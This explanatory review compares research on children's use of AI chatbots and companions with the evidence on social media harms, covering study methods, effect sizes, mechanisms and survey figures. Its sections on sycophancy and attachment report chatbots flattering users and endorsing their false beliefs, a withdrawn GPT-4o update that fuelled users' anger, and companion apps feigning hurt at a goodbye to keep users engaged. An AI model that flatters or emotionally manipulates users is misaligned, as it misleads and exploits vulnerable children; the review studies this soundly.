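# AI Companions, Persuasive AI and Children's Development, Compared with the Evidence on Social Media Harms

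## What the technologies are and how harm to children is measured

Children use social media and conversational AI for entertainment, schoolwork, advice and company. Social media connects them with other people and shows them what others post. Conversational AI, or a chatbot, holds a dialogue in writing or speech using a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Psychologists have argued for well over a decade about whether social media harms young people. ChatGPT, which made chatbots familiar, appeared only in late 2022, and people infer much of what they expect chatbots to do to children from the social media debate. These inferences may be sound for some harms and wrong for others. Checking them requires some knowledge of the products, how children change as they grow, and how much a given study can prove.

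### Feeds, assistants and companions

*Social Media and Adolescent Health* (US National Academies, 2024) defines social media broadly, as interactive technologies for creating and sharing information and expression "through virtual communities and networks". The definition covers video sites, blogs and online games as well as Instagram. On many of these platforms, a recommender system chooses which posts or videos each user sees. Platform owners usually earn money from advertising, and that revenue tends to rise with the time users spend. The National Academies report therefore pays particular attention to features that lengthen a visit, such as automatic scrolling, push notifications, badges and public counts of likes.

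A chatbot can converse with a person without any other users. It bases each reply on what that person has just written and, increasingly, on a stored record of earlier conversations. Companies market some chatbots as AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, mainly for tasks and information, and others as AI companions, such as Character.AI and Replika, mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support.

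Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, sorted products by this marketing when they surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The method is easy to apply, but it reveals little about what goes on in the chat. Both types now offer memory, personalisation and human-like talk, as the researchers acknowledged, and half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for some personal or social purpose. (That category is wide. It includes questions about physical health, which a child might equally have typed into a search engine.)

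Assistants and companions also overlap in how they are built. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), both increasingly run on the same agent architectures, meaning the software around the model that lets it remember and act, and a companion differs in its relational purpose and the settings that support it. Users do not always keep to the intended purpose. For *Digital Companionship* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who spent more than three hours a week with ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30. Some confided in ChatGPT about their feelings, and others used Replika for help with writing. The researchers found these heavy users partly through online fan groups, so the study shows that some adults use the products this way but not how often children do.

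The definition of an AI companion can change estimates of use severalfold. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, count ChatGPT as a companion whenever a young person uses it to talk about their day or share feelings. On that broad definition, a survey they cite found that about three quarters of 13-to-17-year-olds had used an AI companion. On eSafety's definition, 8% of Australian children had. Age and country explain some of the gap, but the definition probably explains much of it. Asking about companionship use is safer, meaning use of any chatbot, whatever its label, for company, comfort or personal talk.

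Chatbots and social media also overlap. Snapchat has put a chatbot, My AI, inside its social app. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites this as an example of how teenagers encounter the technology without seeking it out.

Persuasive AI is conversational AI that changes what users believe or do, whether or not its makers intend it to. The term can apply to any chatbot, including an assistant whose answers correct a child's false belief about vaccines or a companion whose replies keep a child online past midnight. The National Academies committee used a similar phrase, "persuasive design", for the scrolling and notifications that draw people back to a site. Those features work on users' attention, but a chatbot can also present arguments.

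### Early childhood, the preteen years and adolescence

*Navigating the risks and benefits of AI use in children* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) describes a review by researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that sorts the risks of generative AI into three age groups. Children under 6 may have trouble telling an AI from a person, and the reviewers want a parent with them when they use it. Children aged 6 to 11 may fail to spot misinformation and may rely on AI to do their homework. From age 12, children may spend time with AI instead of friends, or ask it about suicide and get an inappropriate answer. Many children start using chatbots and social media in the preteen years, roughly 9 to 12, which overlap the two older groups.

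Between about 9 and 17, children turn from their parents towards their peers, and their peers' approval or rejection matters more to them. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of developmental research and expert consultations, explains that quarrels and snubs, though uncomfortable, are useful because they violate teenagers' expectations, which prompts them to change their beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot that tends to agree gives them fewer such experiences.

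Self-control develops over the same years, but unevenly. The brain systems that respond to reward tend to mature before the prefrontal systems that restrain impulses and plan ahead. Teenagers can therefore reason well in a calm setting and still choose badly when friends are watching or a reward is close. The National Academies committee thought this made it harder for them to stop using social media. Teenagers are also working out who they are by trying out opinions and ways of speaking, preferably where no parent can see, and private accounts and private chats both let them do that.

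Young people are also still developing the ability to judge sources and the habit of seeking help, as researchers with a long-running study of Bradford families note in *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*. Chatbots also require a child to judge what kind of mind, if any, they are dealing with. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, thoughts or intentions to a machine, appears to be stronger in younger adolescents, and Kim and colleagues cite work in which some under 15 described chatbots as friends much like their human ones. Teaching children that a chatbot is not a person may not prevent this, since Neugnot-Cerioli reports that many teenagers already know it and still feel that the chatbot is someone. Interactivity may strengthen the feeling. *What Parents Can See* (2026) suggests that trust may form faster with AI companions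 than with the media figures studied in earlier research, who could not answer back.

Social media research already shows that age matters. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) analysed British data on 84,011 people aged 10 to 80 and found that the link between heavier use and lower life satisfaction was strongest in younger adolescents. When they followed 17,409 people aged 10 to 21, they found a sensitive period at about 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. A study that pooled everyone aged 10 to 21 would find a weaker average link and miss these differences.

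### What each kind of study can show

A cross-sectional survey questions many children once. It can show how common an experience is and what tends to go with it, if the sample resembles the population and the children answer truthfully. Herbert and colleagues recruited children through parents on a commercial panel, then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the Australian population on age, gender, region and other traits. Weighting cannot correct for whatever makes a family join a panel. The researchers also warned that some children may have hidden their use of companions.

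A cohort study measures the same people repeatedly, so it can show which change came first. A single survey can only make between-person comparisons, such as heavy users against light users, who may also differ in temperament, income and other ways. A cohort study can also make within-person comparisons, such as the same child in a year of heavy use and a year of light use, so the child's stable characteristics can't explain the difference. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019) separated the two in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* and judged the effects "small at best". Influence ran in both directions, and the results depended on the method of analysis.

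In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. The groups therefore differ at the start only by luck, and any later difference too large to be luck must come from the treatment. Trials provide the strongest evidence of cause, but only for a narrow range of questions. Researchers cannot ethically assign children to watch self-harm videos. Most trials last weeks, which is too short to measure the long-term effects that parents worry about. And a girl who gives up her phone while all her friends keep theirs has a quite different experience from a girl at a school where nobody has one.

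A natural experiment uses a change that researchers did not control, such as a new law or the launch or withdrawal of a product. Australia may offer one, because its codes to protect children from harmful material on AI services took effect on 9 March 2026, five days after the eSafety survey closed. Repeating the survey would allow a before-and-after comparison. But the chatbots and what is popular among 13-year-olds will also have changed by then, and without a comparison country that lacks such codes, it would be hard to tell which change caused any difference.

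In product tests, which involve no children, researchers pose as a child, send a chatbot a set of prompts or open a new account on a platform, and record what they receive. They learn what the product will deliver to a child who behaves as they did, but not how many children behave that way or how the material affects them. The results can also become obsolete within months as models change.

Case reports, such as coroners' findings and court files, follow one child's history closely and sometimes include the chat log. They can reveal harms that survey designers did not think to ask about, but they cannot show how common those harms are. Accounts that people volunteer online have the same limitation, because teenagers with little to report have little reason to write. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930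 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companions, and found comfort and recognition in them as well as dependence, guilt and grief.

### Confounding and reverse causation

Confounding occurs when a third factor causes both things researchers measured. The National Academies committee gave the example of a teenager who learns that their parents are divorcing and immediately turns to social media for solace or distraction. The low mood may take months to surface. A cohort study would then record a rise in use followed by a fall in mood, as it would if social media had done the harm, even though the divorce caused both. A within-person comparison would not solve the problem, because the divorce happened between two rounds of questions. Statistical adjustment would help only if researchers had recorded the divorce.

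Reverse causation means that the supposed effect is actually the cause. Children may download a companion because they are lonely, which is known as compensatory use. A survey will then find companion users lonelier than other children even if the app has no effect or helps them. Kim and colleagues had 284 children aged 11 to 15 read two transcripts, each under 200 words, in which a chatbot advised a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas. One chatbot was warm and promised always to listen, while the other was kind but pointed out that an AI has no feelings. The children who preferred the warm one reported worse relations with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the rest. Reading the transcripts cannot have harmed the children's relationships, so the finding suggests that distress draws children towards warm chatbots. It is not conclusive, because 94% of the children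 had used chatbots before, and that earlier use could have affected both their relationships and their preferences.

Time spent on social media has a small but consistent correlation with poorer mental health. *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), written by academics for the British government's technology department, DSIT, says the correlation could reflect harm, reverse causation or confounding. Its search for reviews of the same question about AI chat apps found none.

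### Effect sizes

Studies report the size of a difference in several units, and the same result can sound alarming in one and trivial in another. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.1 therefore accounts for 1% of the variation (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). This does not mean that the technology affects 1% of children. If use and wellbeing both follow a bell curve, and heavier use has a correlation of 0.1 with poorer wellbeing, about 53 in every 100 children in the heavier-using half will be in the half with poorer wellbeing, compared with 47 in every 100 in the lighter-using half.

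Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, children rated how human each chatbot seemed on a five-point scale, giving the warm one an average of 4.03 and the plain one 3.30. The difference is 0.73 points and the standard deviation is about 1.05, so d is roughly 0.7. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same calculation for trust gives about 0.3. Both figures measure first impressions of a transcript, and a large effect on those impressions may come with little or no effect on a child's life.

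Odds ratios cause the most confusion. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 5% of children have a problem, the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.105, which is a rate of about 9.5%. That means about 95 children in 1,000 have the problem instead of 50. The number of extra cases from doubling the odds depends heavily on how common the problem was to begin with.

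| Rate before | Rate after the odds double | Extra cases per 1,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1.2% | 6 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 45 |
| 40% | 57% | 171 |

The first row matches the share of Americans who have anorexia at some point in their lives, according to an estimate cited by the National Academies committee. Six more cases per 1,000 would be grave for the families but would barely change the average score in a national survey.

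Averages can hide harm even when the outcome is common. Suppose an app lowers the wellbeing of 50 children in 1,000 by one standard deviation and does not affect the other 950. The average falls by 0.05 standard deviations, too little for many studies to distinguish from zero. If the app also raises the wellbeing of 50 isolated children by the same amount, the average does not change. The National Academies committee thought that good and bad experiences offsetting each other might explain the small associations found for social media.

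An app that harms nobody would also produce an average effect near zero, so researchers who claim that a vulnerable minority exists have to identify it. They can measure the same children often enough to estimate an effect for each, or name the group in advance and recruit enough of its members. Recruiting enough can be difficult. Of the 1,950 children in the eSafety survey, 34 were trans or gender-diverse, too few for Herbert and colleagues to compare them with other children.

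## Theories of harm: which mechanisms carry over from feeds to chatbots

A theory of harm sets out the steps by which a product could leave a child worse off. It can suggest, before a study begins, which children are vulnerable and what the study should find if the theory is right. Most theories about social media depend on a child's exposure to other people's approval, good looks or cruelty. A chat with a bot involves no other people, so some of those theories lack a necessary step. Theories that require only that time spent on a product leaves less time for other things apply to chatbots almost unchanged.

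### Likes, feeds and other people

Commentators often liken social media to a Skinner box, the cage in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested the comparison on more than a million posts by about 4,000 people, treating each post as a press of the lever and the likes it received as the food. In the model, someone who has recently received many likes misses more likes by waiting, so they post again sooner, until the effort of posting again outweighs the gain. The model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. When the researchers varied the likes in an online experiment, people's posting changed as the model predicted.

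Teenagers appear to react slightly more strongly to likes than adults do. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) used a similar model to compare 7,718 Instagram users with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 in their thirties. The learning rate, which measures how far one surprising count of likes shifts a person's behaviour, was 44% higher in the teenagers, but it varies so much between people that the standardised difference was only d = 0.08. In a separate experiment, participants posted memes and received around 30 likes for each, then only 6 to 18. The mood of the 16-to-20-year-olds fell about twice as far as that of the adults. The researchers had also expected the younger group to cut back more on posting, but it did not.

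Some critics claim that platforms ration rewards unpredictably, like a slot machine. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), a theoretical paper on status and polarisation, found no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms do this. Likes arrive irregularly, but perhaps only because people give them irregularly. Chatbots answer every message, usually promptly and pleasantly. They should therefore be less compelling than feeds if people return to feeds because the rewards are unpredictable, but they may be more compelling if prompt attention is enough. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* leans towards the second view.

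A feed also supplies the next item without a request, whereas a chatbot normally stops after each reply until the child writes again. Companion apps can remove that pause. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) describes companions that start conversations by sending texts, voice notes and even "selfies", which work much like notifications.

Social comparison theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954, holds that people without an objective standard judge themselves against others, and tend to feel worse when the others seem better off. Feeds are full of flattering pictures, and according to *Longitudinal effects of social media feedback on psychological distress in young adults* (2026), visible counts of likes and followers add opportunities for comparison. A text chat has no classmates to compare oneself with, but chatbots can still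 convey appearance ideals. The review of adolescent mental health cites a study in which chatbots often answered teenagers' questions about weight and looks in terms of what society admires.

Chatbots also lack public ratings. *Digital stress and friendship conflict in adolescence* (2025) describes a framework by Nesi and colleagues that lists eight features through which social media changes friendship. Two of them, publicness and quantifiability, have no equivalent in a private chat. When a child's joke falls flat with a chatbot, classmates don't see it and there is no count of likes. Another feature, availability, is greater with chatbots because they can reply even when friends are asleep.

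Cyberbullying requires another person, so it does not carry over directly to conversations with a chatbot. Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, argues that child safety policy has focused for thirty years on who is talking to a child, and that with an AI assistant there is no such person. Chatbots can still produce insults or press a child to reveal secrets, but the words do not come from someone the child must face at school. Cyberbullying becomes possible again when companies add social features to chatbots. Denver's schools blocked ChatGPT partly because of a new group chat for 20 people. Children can also use AI to abuse their peers, for example by making fake sexual images of a classmate.

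Recommender systems may do harm by repetition. When a child in low spirits lingers on a video about self-harm, the system treats the extra viewing time as interest and shows more such videos. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, point out that these algorithms mainly amplify existing content, while generative AI composes something new for each user. They propose a different loop, in which a vulnerable user receives affirmation, stays longer and comes to depend on it. This loop usually starts with something the child has typed, which may protect children who never raise the subject. If a child does raise it, moderators have no harmful post to delete, because the chatbot writes each reply afresh.

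### Displacement and compensatory use

According to displacement theory, the harm from screen use depends on the activity it replaces, so an hour of sleep lost to a companion is as harmful as an hour lost to videos. *Digital distraction and adolescent development* (2026) argues that the effects of phones depend partly on whether they replace good offline experiences or strengthen existing relationships. Talking to a companion cannot directly strengthen a friendship the way messaging a friend can. A sociable child might therefore lose more from an hour with a companion than from an hour of messaging, while a child who would otherwise have sat alone might lose almost nothing.

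Families disagree about which relationships chatbots displace. *What Parents Can See* compares Reddit posts by teenagers and parents. Both groups mentioned social displacement about equally often (roughly 9%), but the parents mostly described losing conversations with their own child, not the child losing touch with peers. The psychologist Thao Ha and colleagues also warn of "relational displacement", and one of their examples is a pupil who asks AI for homework help instead of a classmate (ASU News, *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*).

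Compensatory use theory holds that distress comes first and leads children to use chatbots more, whereas displacement theory holds that use rises first and friendship or sleep then suffers. If the compensatory theory is right, use should fall again once the trouble at home or school ends, and lonely children should use chatbots more than other children do for company but not for help with algebra. Chatbots may draw lonely children more strongly than social media does, because they offer attention without the risk of rejection. Both theories can be true of the same child. A girl who loses her friends in September may turn to a companion chatbot for comfort and by spring have stopped trying to make new friends.

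### How training produces sycophancy

After a language model has learned to produce text, developers train it to give better answers, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a program that scores any reply so that the gap between two scores reflects how often people would choose one over the other. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often.

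*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this procedure can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency. In the simplest case, a user states a false belief and the chatbot can either agree or correct it. If people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the gap between the two replies' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where β measures how hard the developers push the model towards high scores. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5. If people prefer the correction, the same formula means that more training reduces sycophancy.

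To test whether real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of many replies increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

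How much people prefer agreement is less clear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that raters in three collections preferred the more validating reply by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, often most strongly when the user was right. The collections differed on users' invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the cases most relevant to a teenager's quarrels. In these cases, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating reply by 23 points, while raters in a collection designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less validating one.

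A weak average preference can still have a large effect because training may magnify it, but ratings are probably not the whole explanation. Developers can also have another AI model grade replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, and some of the criteria rewarded replies for validating the user's views. They picked 20 values likely to encourage such validation and trained a small model on each. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when they trained it on the opposite values.

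In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training signals. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do when they vote.

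Developers can counter sycophancy by subtracting points during training from any reply that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement. Applying it requires software that reliably recognises agreement, and they did not test it on a working chatbot. Sycophancy can therefore differ between versions of a model, and the same child may encounter more or less of it after an update.

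### Memory, warmth and attachment

Remembering details about a user can make a chatbot more agreeable than its training alone did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before a message designed to tempt them into agreeing. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for one model to 21 for another. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The test measures how sensitive the models are to a profile, so it doesn't show how often this happens to real users.

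Memory also gives the user and the companion a shared history. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that companions seem to reciprocate because they respond to what the user has just said, remember details from earlier conversations, and present a recognisable personality. If a companion then forgets a detail or goes offline, it can feel to the user like a break in a friendship.

According to one theory that Neugnot-Cerioli draws on, people anthropomorphize something more when their knowledge of other humans comes readily to mind, when they want to understand how it will behave, and when they want company. Conversation brings human comparisons to mind almost automatically, and loneliness should strengthen the wish for company. Designers can make a chatbot seem more or less human. At a workshop that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, groups wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous.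 Both gave much the same practical advice, but one added that the chatbot had been through such jealousy at the teenager's age. A filter for harmful content would not block that reply.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) uses attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain infants' bonds with their carers, to explain users' bonds with AI companions. De Freitas argues that users show the theory's four signs of attachment: they seek closeness, feel distress at separation, turn to the companion for comfort, and use it as a secure base from which to explore the world. A companion is always available and reliably validates the user, whereas celebrities cannot answer and human friends are sometimes busy or critical. It can also appear to need the user. Some apps respond to a goodbye with simulated hurt, which appeals to the user's wish to look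 after others. De Freitas predicts that this tactic will work best on users who are already attached, and that users who feel responsible for a companion will invest less care in people. Much of the evidence for attachment comes from Replika users, and the evidence that companions serve as a secure base is the most tentative.

### Disagreement and repair

A child whose chatbot replaces friends gets less practice at quarrelling and making up. Ha and colleagues add that teenagers may come to expect instant replies and constant validation from friends and partners, which they call "maladaptive relational learning". *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* (2026) describes a possible cycle in which real people disappoint the teenager, who then withdraws and relies on AI even more.

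That paper makes the risk conditional on long-term, exclusive reliance. A child who chats to a companion for an hour in the evening has usually spent the day with classmates and teachers who are willing to disagree. The theory applies best to children with few such contacts, and the theory of compensatory use predicts that these children are the most drawn to companions.

The table sorts the mechanisms by how far they carry over from social media and, for each one, gives a result that would support it in chatbots.

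| Mechanism | From feeds to chatbots | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards | Changed | Apps that send surprise messages hold children longer than apps that only answer |
| Endless feeds and notifications | Changed | Sessions lengthen when the app writes first or resists a goodbye |
| Comparison with peers | Mostly absent | Text chats affect body image less than image feeds do |
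| Public ratings | Absent | Mood does not drop after a poor public score, because there is none |
| Aggression by peers | Absent without group features | Hostile replies upset children, but without humiliation in front of classmates |
| Repeated distressing content | Changed | Risk is concentrated in children who raise the subject, and grows over long conversations |
| Displacement | Carried over | Use rises first, then sleep or time with friends falls |
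| Compensatory use | Carried over | Distress comes first, and leads mainly to companionship use |
| Constant availability | Carried over, and greater | Use rises at night and at moments of distress |
| Sycophancy | New | Children grow surer of mistaken beliefs, more so with some model versions |
| Memory | Changed | Agreement and attachment increase when memory is on |
| Relational language and anthropomorphism | Changed | The same advice creates more attachment in warmer wording, especially among lonely children |
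| Loss of practice in disagreement | Changed | Children who replace friends with chatbots handle later conflicts worse |

### Advertising, subscriptions and gifts

Unlike advertising, a flat subscription earns an AI company no more when users stay longer. Because the company pays for the computing power behind each reply, its most profitable subscriber may be one who seldom writes. The company still needs that subscriber to renew, and attachment is a strong reason to do so. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that subscriptions, limits on memory and changes to the model can turn emotional attachment into economic dependence. A teenager who stops paying might lose features that made a companion seem to know them.

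Firmino and Vosloo report that users of companion apps can buy their companions virtual flowers, chocolates or cars, and that some apps admit to using sensitive personal data to improve their advertising. According to De Freitas, these apps typically make money from engagement, which gives them much the same reason as a social media company to keep users from leaving. If incentives affect how apps behave, companions that sell gifts are likely to put more pressure on users to stay than assistants that sell subscriptions.

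A company can also reward flattery without meaning to. OpenAI compares versions of a model partly by users' ratings and patterns of use, and both may favour a version that tells people what they like to hear.

### The case for benefit

Several features that worry researchers also support a rival theory, that a chatbot helps a child turn to other people. Users tend to disclose more when they expect less judgement, so a boy who is ashamed of being bullied might tell a chatbot before he tells anyone else, then rehearse what to say to a teacher. Ha and colleagues think teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+, or who have little access to counselling, may gain most because they have fewer alternatives. The rival theory also fits with attachment theory, in which comfort is useful partly because it gives people the confidence to go out and try things.

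The rehearsal theory predicts that children will talk to people more, or more successfully, after using chatbots, while the substitution theory predicts that they will talk to people less. Both theories predict that children will be satisfied with the chatbot, so their satisfaction cannot show which theory is right. *Conversational AI and Personal Growth* (2026) similarly proposes that researchers judge these systems by whether users develop, and not by symptom relief or engagement alone.

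Supporters of the benefit theory disagree about which features to keep. De Freitas would keep constant availability and validation but remove simulated distress and abrupt updates. Neugnot-Cerioli sees unconditional validation as one of the main dangers for adolescents and favours tools with a limited purpose, such as coaching for a difficult conversation, that direct teenagers back to friends and trusted adults. Age may account for some of this disagreement, since a 12-year-old is still learning how to argue and has more to lose than an experienced adult from talking to a chatbot that never argues.

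### Whether social media theories fit a partner that replies

Hinduja objects that policymakers are applying rules about dangerous people to software with no person behind it. This is persuasive for bullying and public ratings, but weaker for the displacement of other activities, which never depended on another person. He makes an exception for companions, and accepts that conversations with an assistant can shift over months from homework to private matters. He therefore wants the law to address what a system does well into a conversation, however it is labelled.

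Researchers disagree about whether "parasocial", the usual term for a one-sided bond with a celebrity or fictional character, fits chatbots. Some keep the term because a chatbot has no experience of its own to share. Namvarpour and colleagues note that others find it too narrow for a partner that answers, remembers and changes the course of a conversation. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* (2026) takes a middle position, treating children's bonds with AI as an extension of those studied in parasocial and attachment research rather than as something wholly new.

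The choice of theory affects what researchers ask children. A questionnaire adapted from social media research will probably cover hours of use and the urge to check for messages. It could easily miss a girl who talks to a companion for twenty minutes a day and feels guilty whenever she says goodbye.

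## Surveys of children: chatbot use, cyberbullying and hostile replies

Most of the evidence on children and chatbots comes from surveys, which take weeks rather than the years a cohort study needs. Researchers have surveyed children about cyberbullying for about two decades, long enough to follow victims over time and to pool results across studies. On both subjects, small changes in question wording can greatly change the result.

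### How often children use chatbots, and for what

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Pew's panel recruits households mainly by sampling home addresses at random, according to YouthREX's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*. The eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, which ran from 2 February to 4 March 2026, used a panel that people choose to join. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's online safety, covers 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, whom SSRS surveyed from 18 to 26 March 2026. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries, as reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026).

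In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, and about three in ten used them daily. Net Influencer, a trade news site, reports that 16% used them several times a day or almost constantly. Common Sense Media found that 67% of its younger sample had used a chatbot and that 24% used some form of AI every day, but it counted the AI summaries above search results, which children can hardly avoid. In Australia, 16% of children used a chatbot at least daily. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 American school pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. That survey gave the highest estimate of chatbot use, 90%.

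Many children start using chatbots before 13, the minimum age on most popular ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) draws on a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 American children, in which 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Among those who had used AI the previous day, both teenagers and 9-to-12-year-olds spent about an hour with it. A typical American teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment of all kinds.

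Children use chatbots mostly for information, schoolwork and fun. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported from the Pew survey that 57% of teenagers had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for entertainment. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or emotional support or advice (12%). Common Sense Media found more personal use. Among children who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and 40% had practised conversations or social skills. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did.

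Children may end up using a chatbot for something other than what they came for. In the eSafety survey, 29% of users said they had come for personal support or connection, and only about 5% for company or to feel less lonely, yet 54% had used a chatbot for some personal or social purpose. Herbert and colleagues asked children who had talked to ChatGPT about personal matters when they had started doing so. Only 9% did so from their first use, while 34% started after a few uses and 35% after "lots of times". This fits Hinduja's concern that conversations drift from homework to private matters, though the children were recalling a gradual change and may have misjudged its timing.

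Children use assistants and companions for somewhat different personal purposes. Among children who had used an assistant, 46% had asked one for personal advice and 28% had used it socially, for example to hang out, role-play or flirt. Among companion users, 28% had asked for personal advice and 43% had used one socially, but only 77 children answered those questions about companions. Children aged 10 to 12 were more likely than teenagers to chat with AI as they might with a friend, and the oldest teenagers were more likely to ask it what to do in a difficult situation.

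### Why the share using a companion can be 8%, 33% or 72%

In 2025 Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Gallup's figure was 33% and eSafety's was 8%. All three figures are useful if readers know what each survey measured.

The 72% figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), which surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Robb and Mann told the teenagers that companions were for personal conversation, but that general chatbots such as ChatGPT could also serve as companions. Herbert and colleagues instead asked about named apps and counted only those marketed as companions, so a girl who confided in ChatGPT every night would not count as a companion user. According to Gault, Gallup's 33% had used AI "as a companion", a phrase that respondents may have understood differently.

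Wording explains much more of the gap between 8% and 72% than age does. Excluding the 10-to-12-year-olds raises the Australian figure only from 8% to 10%. Counting any personal or social use of any chatbot as companionship use raises it from 8% to about 43% (54% of the 79% who had used a chatbot at all), or to about 49% among those aged 13 to 17. The 8% and 43% figures come from the same children in the same month, so neither sampling nor nationality can account for the difference between them.

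Pew's survey makes the 72% figure for companion use harder to take literally. About five months after the earlier survey, Pew questioned American teenagers of the same ages and found that 64% used chatbots of any kind. Companions are a type of chatbot, so at least as many teenagers should use chatbots as use companions. Both surveys were meant to represent American teenagers, and the difference is larger than sampling error would usually produce. Some teenagers in the earlier survey probably counted companions they had tried only once, or things they would not have called chatbots. Robb and Mann also asked about purposes and found that 33% of teenagers had used a companion for social interaction or relationships.

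Gallup's survey differs from the other two in age, country and wording, so it is impossible to say how much each affects the results. Country probably matters, since Gault reports that about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI at least daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar share, just over a third, from a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. That survey also relied on young people's own reports of having a companion.

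| Survey | What counted | Ages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues | Use of an app marketed as a companion | 10–17 | 8% |
| McClain and colleagues | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 13–17 | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | Casual conversation with a chatbot | 13–17 | 16% |
| Gault, on Gallup | Use of AI as a companion | 15–22 | 33% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Any personal or social use of a chatbot | 10–17 | 43% |
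| Robb and Mann | Use of a companion, including general chatbots | 13–17 | 72% |

Herbert and colleagues warned of under-reporting, so the true figures could be higher. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant. Children who hide companion use from a parent may also hide it in a survey the parent set up.

Some groups of children are more likely than others to use companion apps. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used one, compared with 7% of children without a disability. Among teenagers who were gay, bisexual, otherwise sexually diverse or still unsure of their sexuality, 27% had used one, compared with 8% of heterosexual teenagers. The 27% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 96 teenagers.

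### Difficulty of stopping

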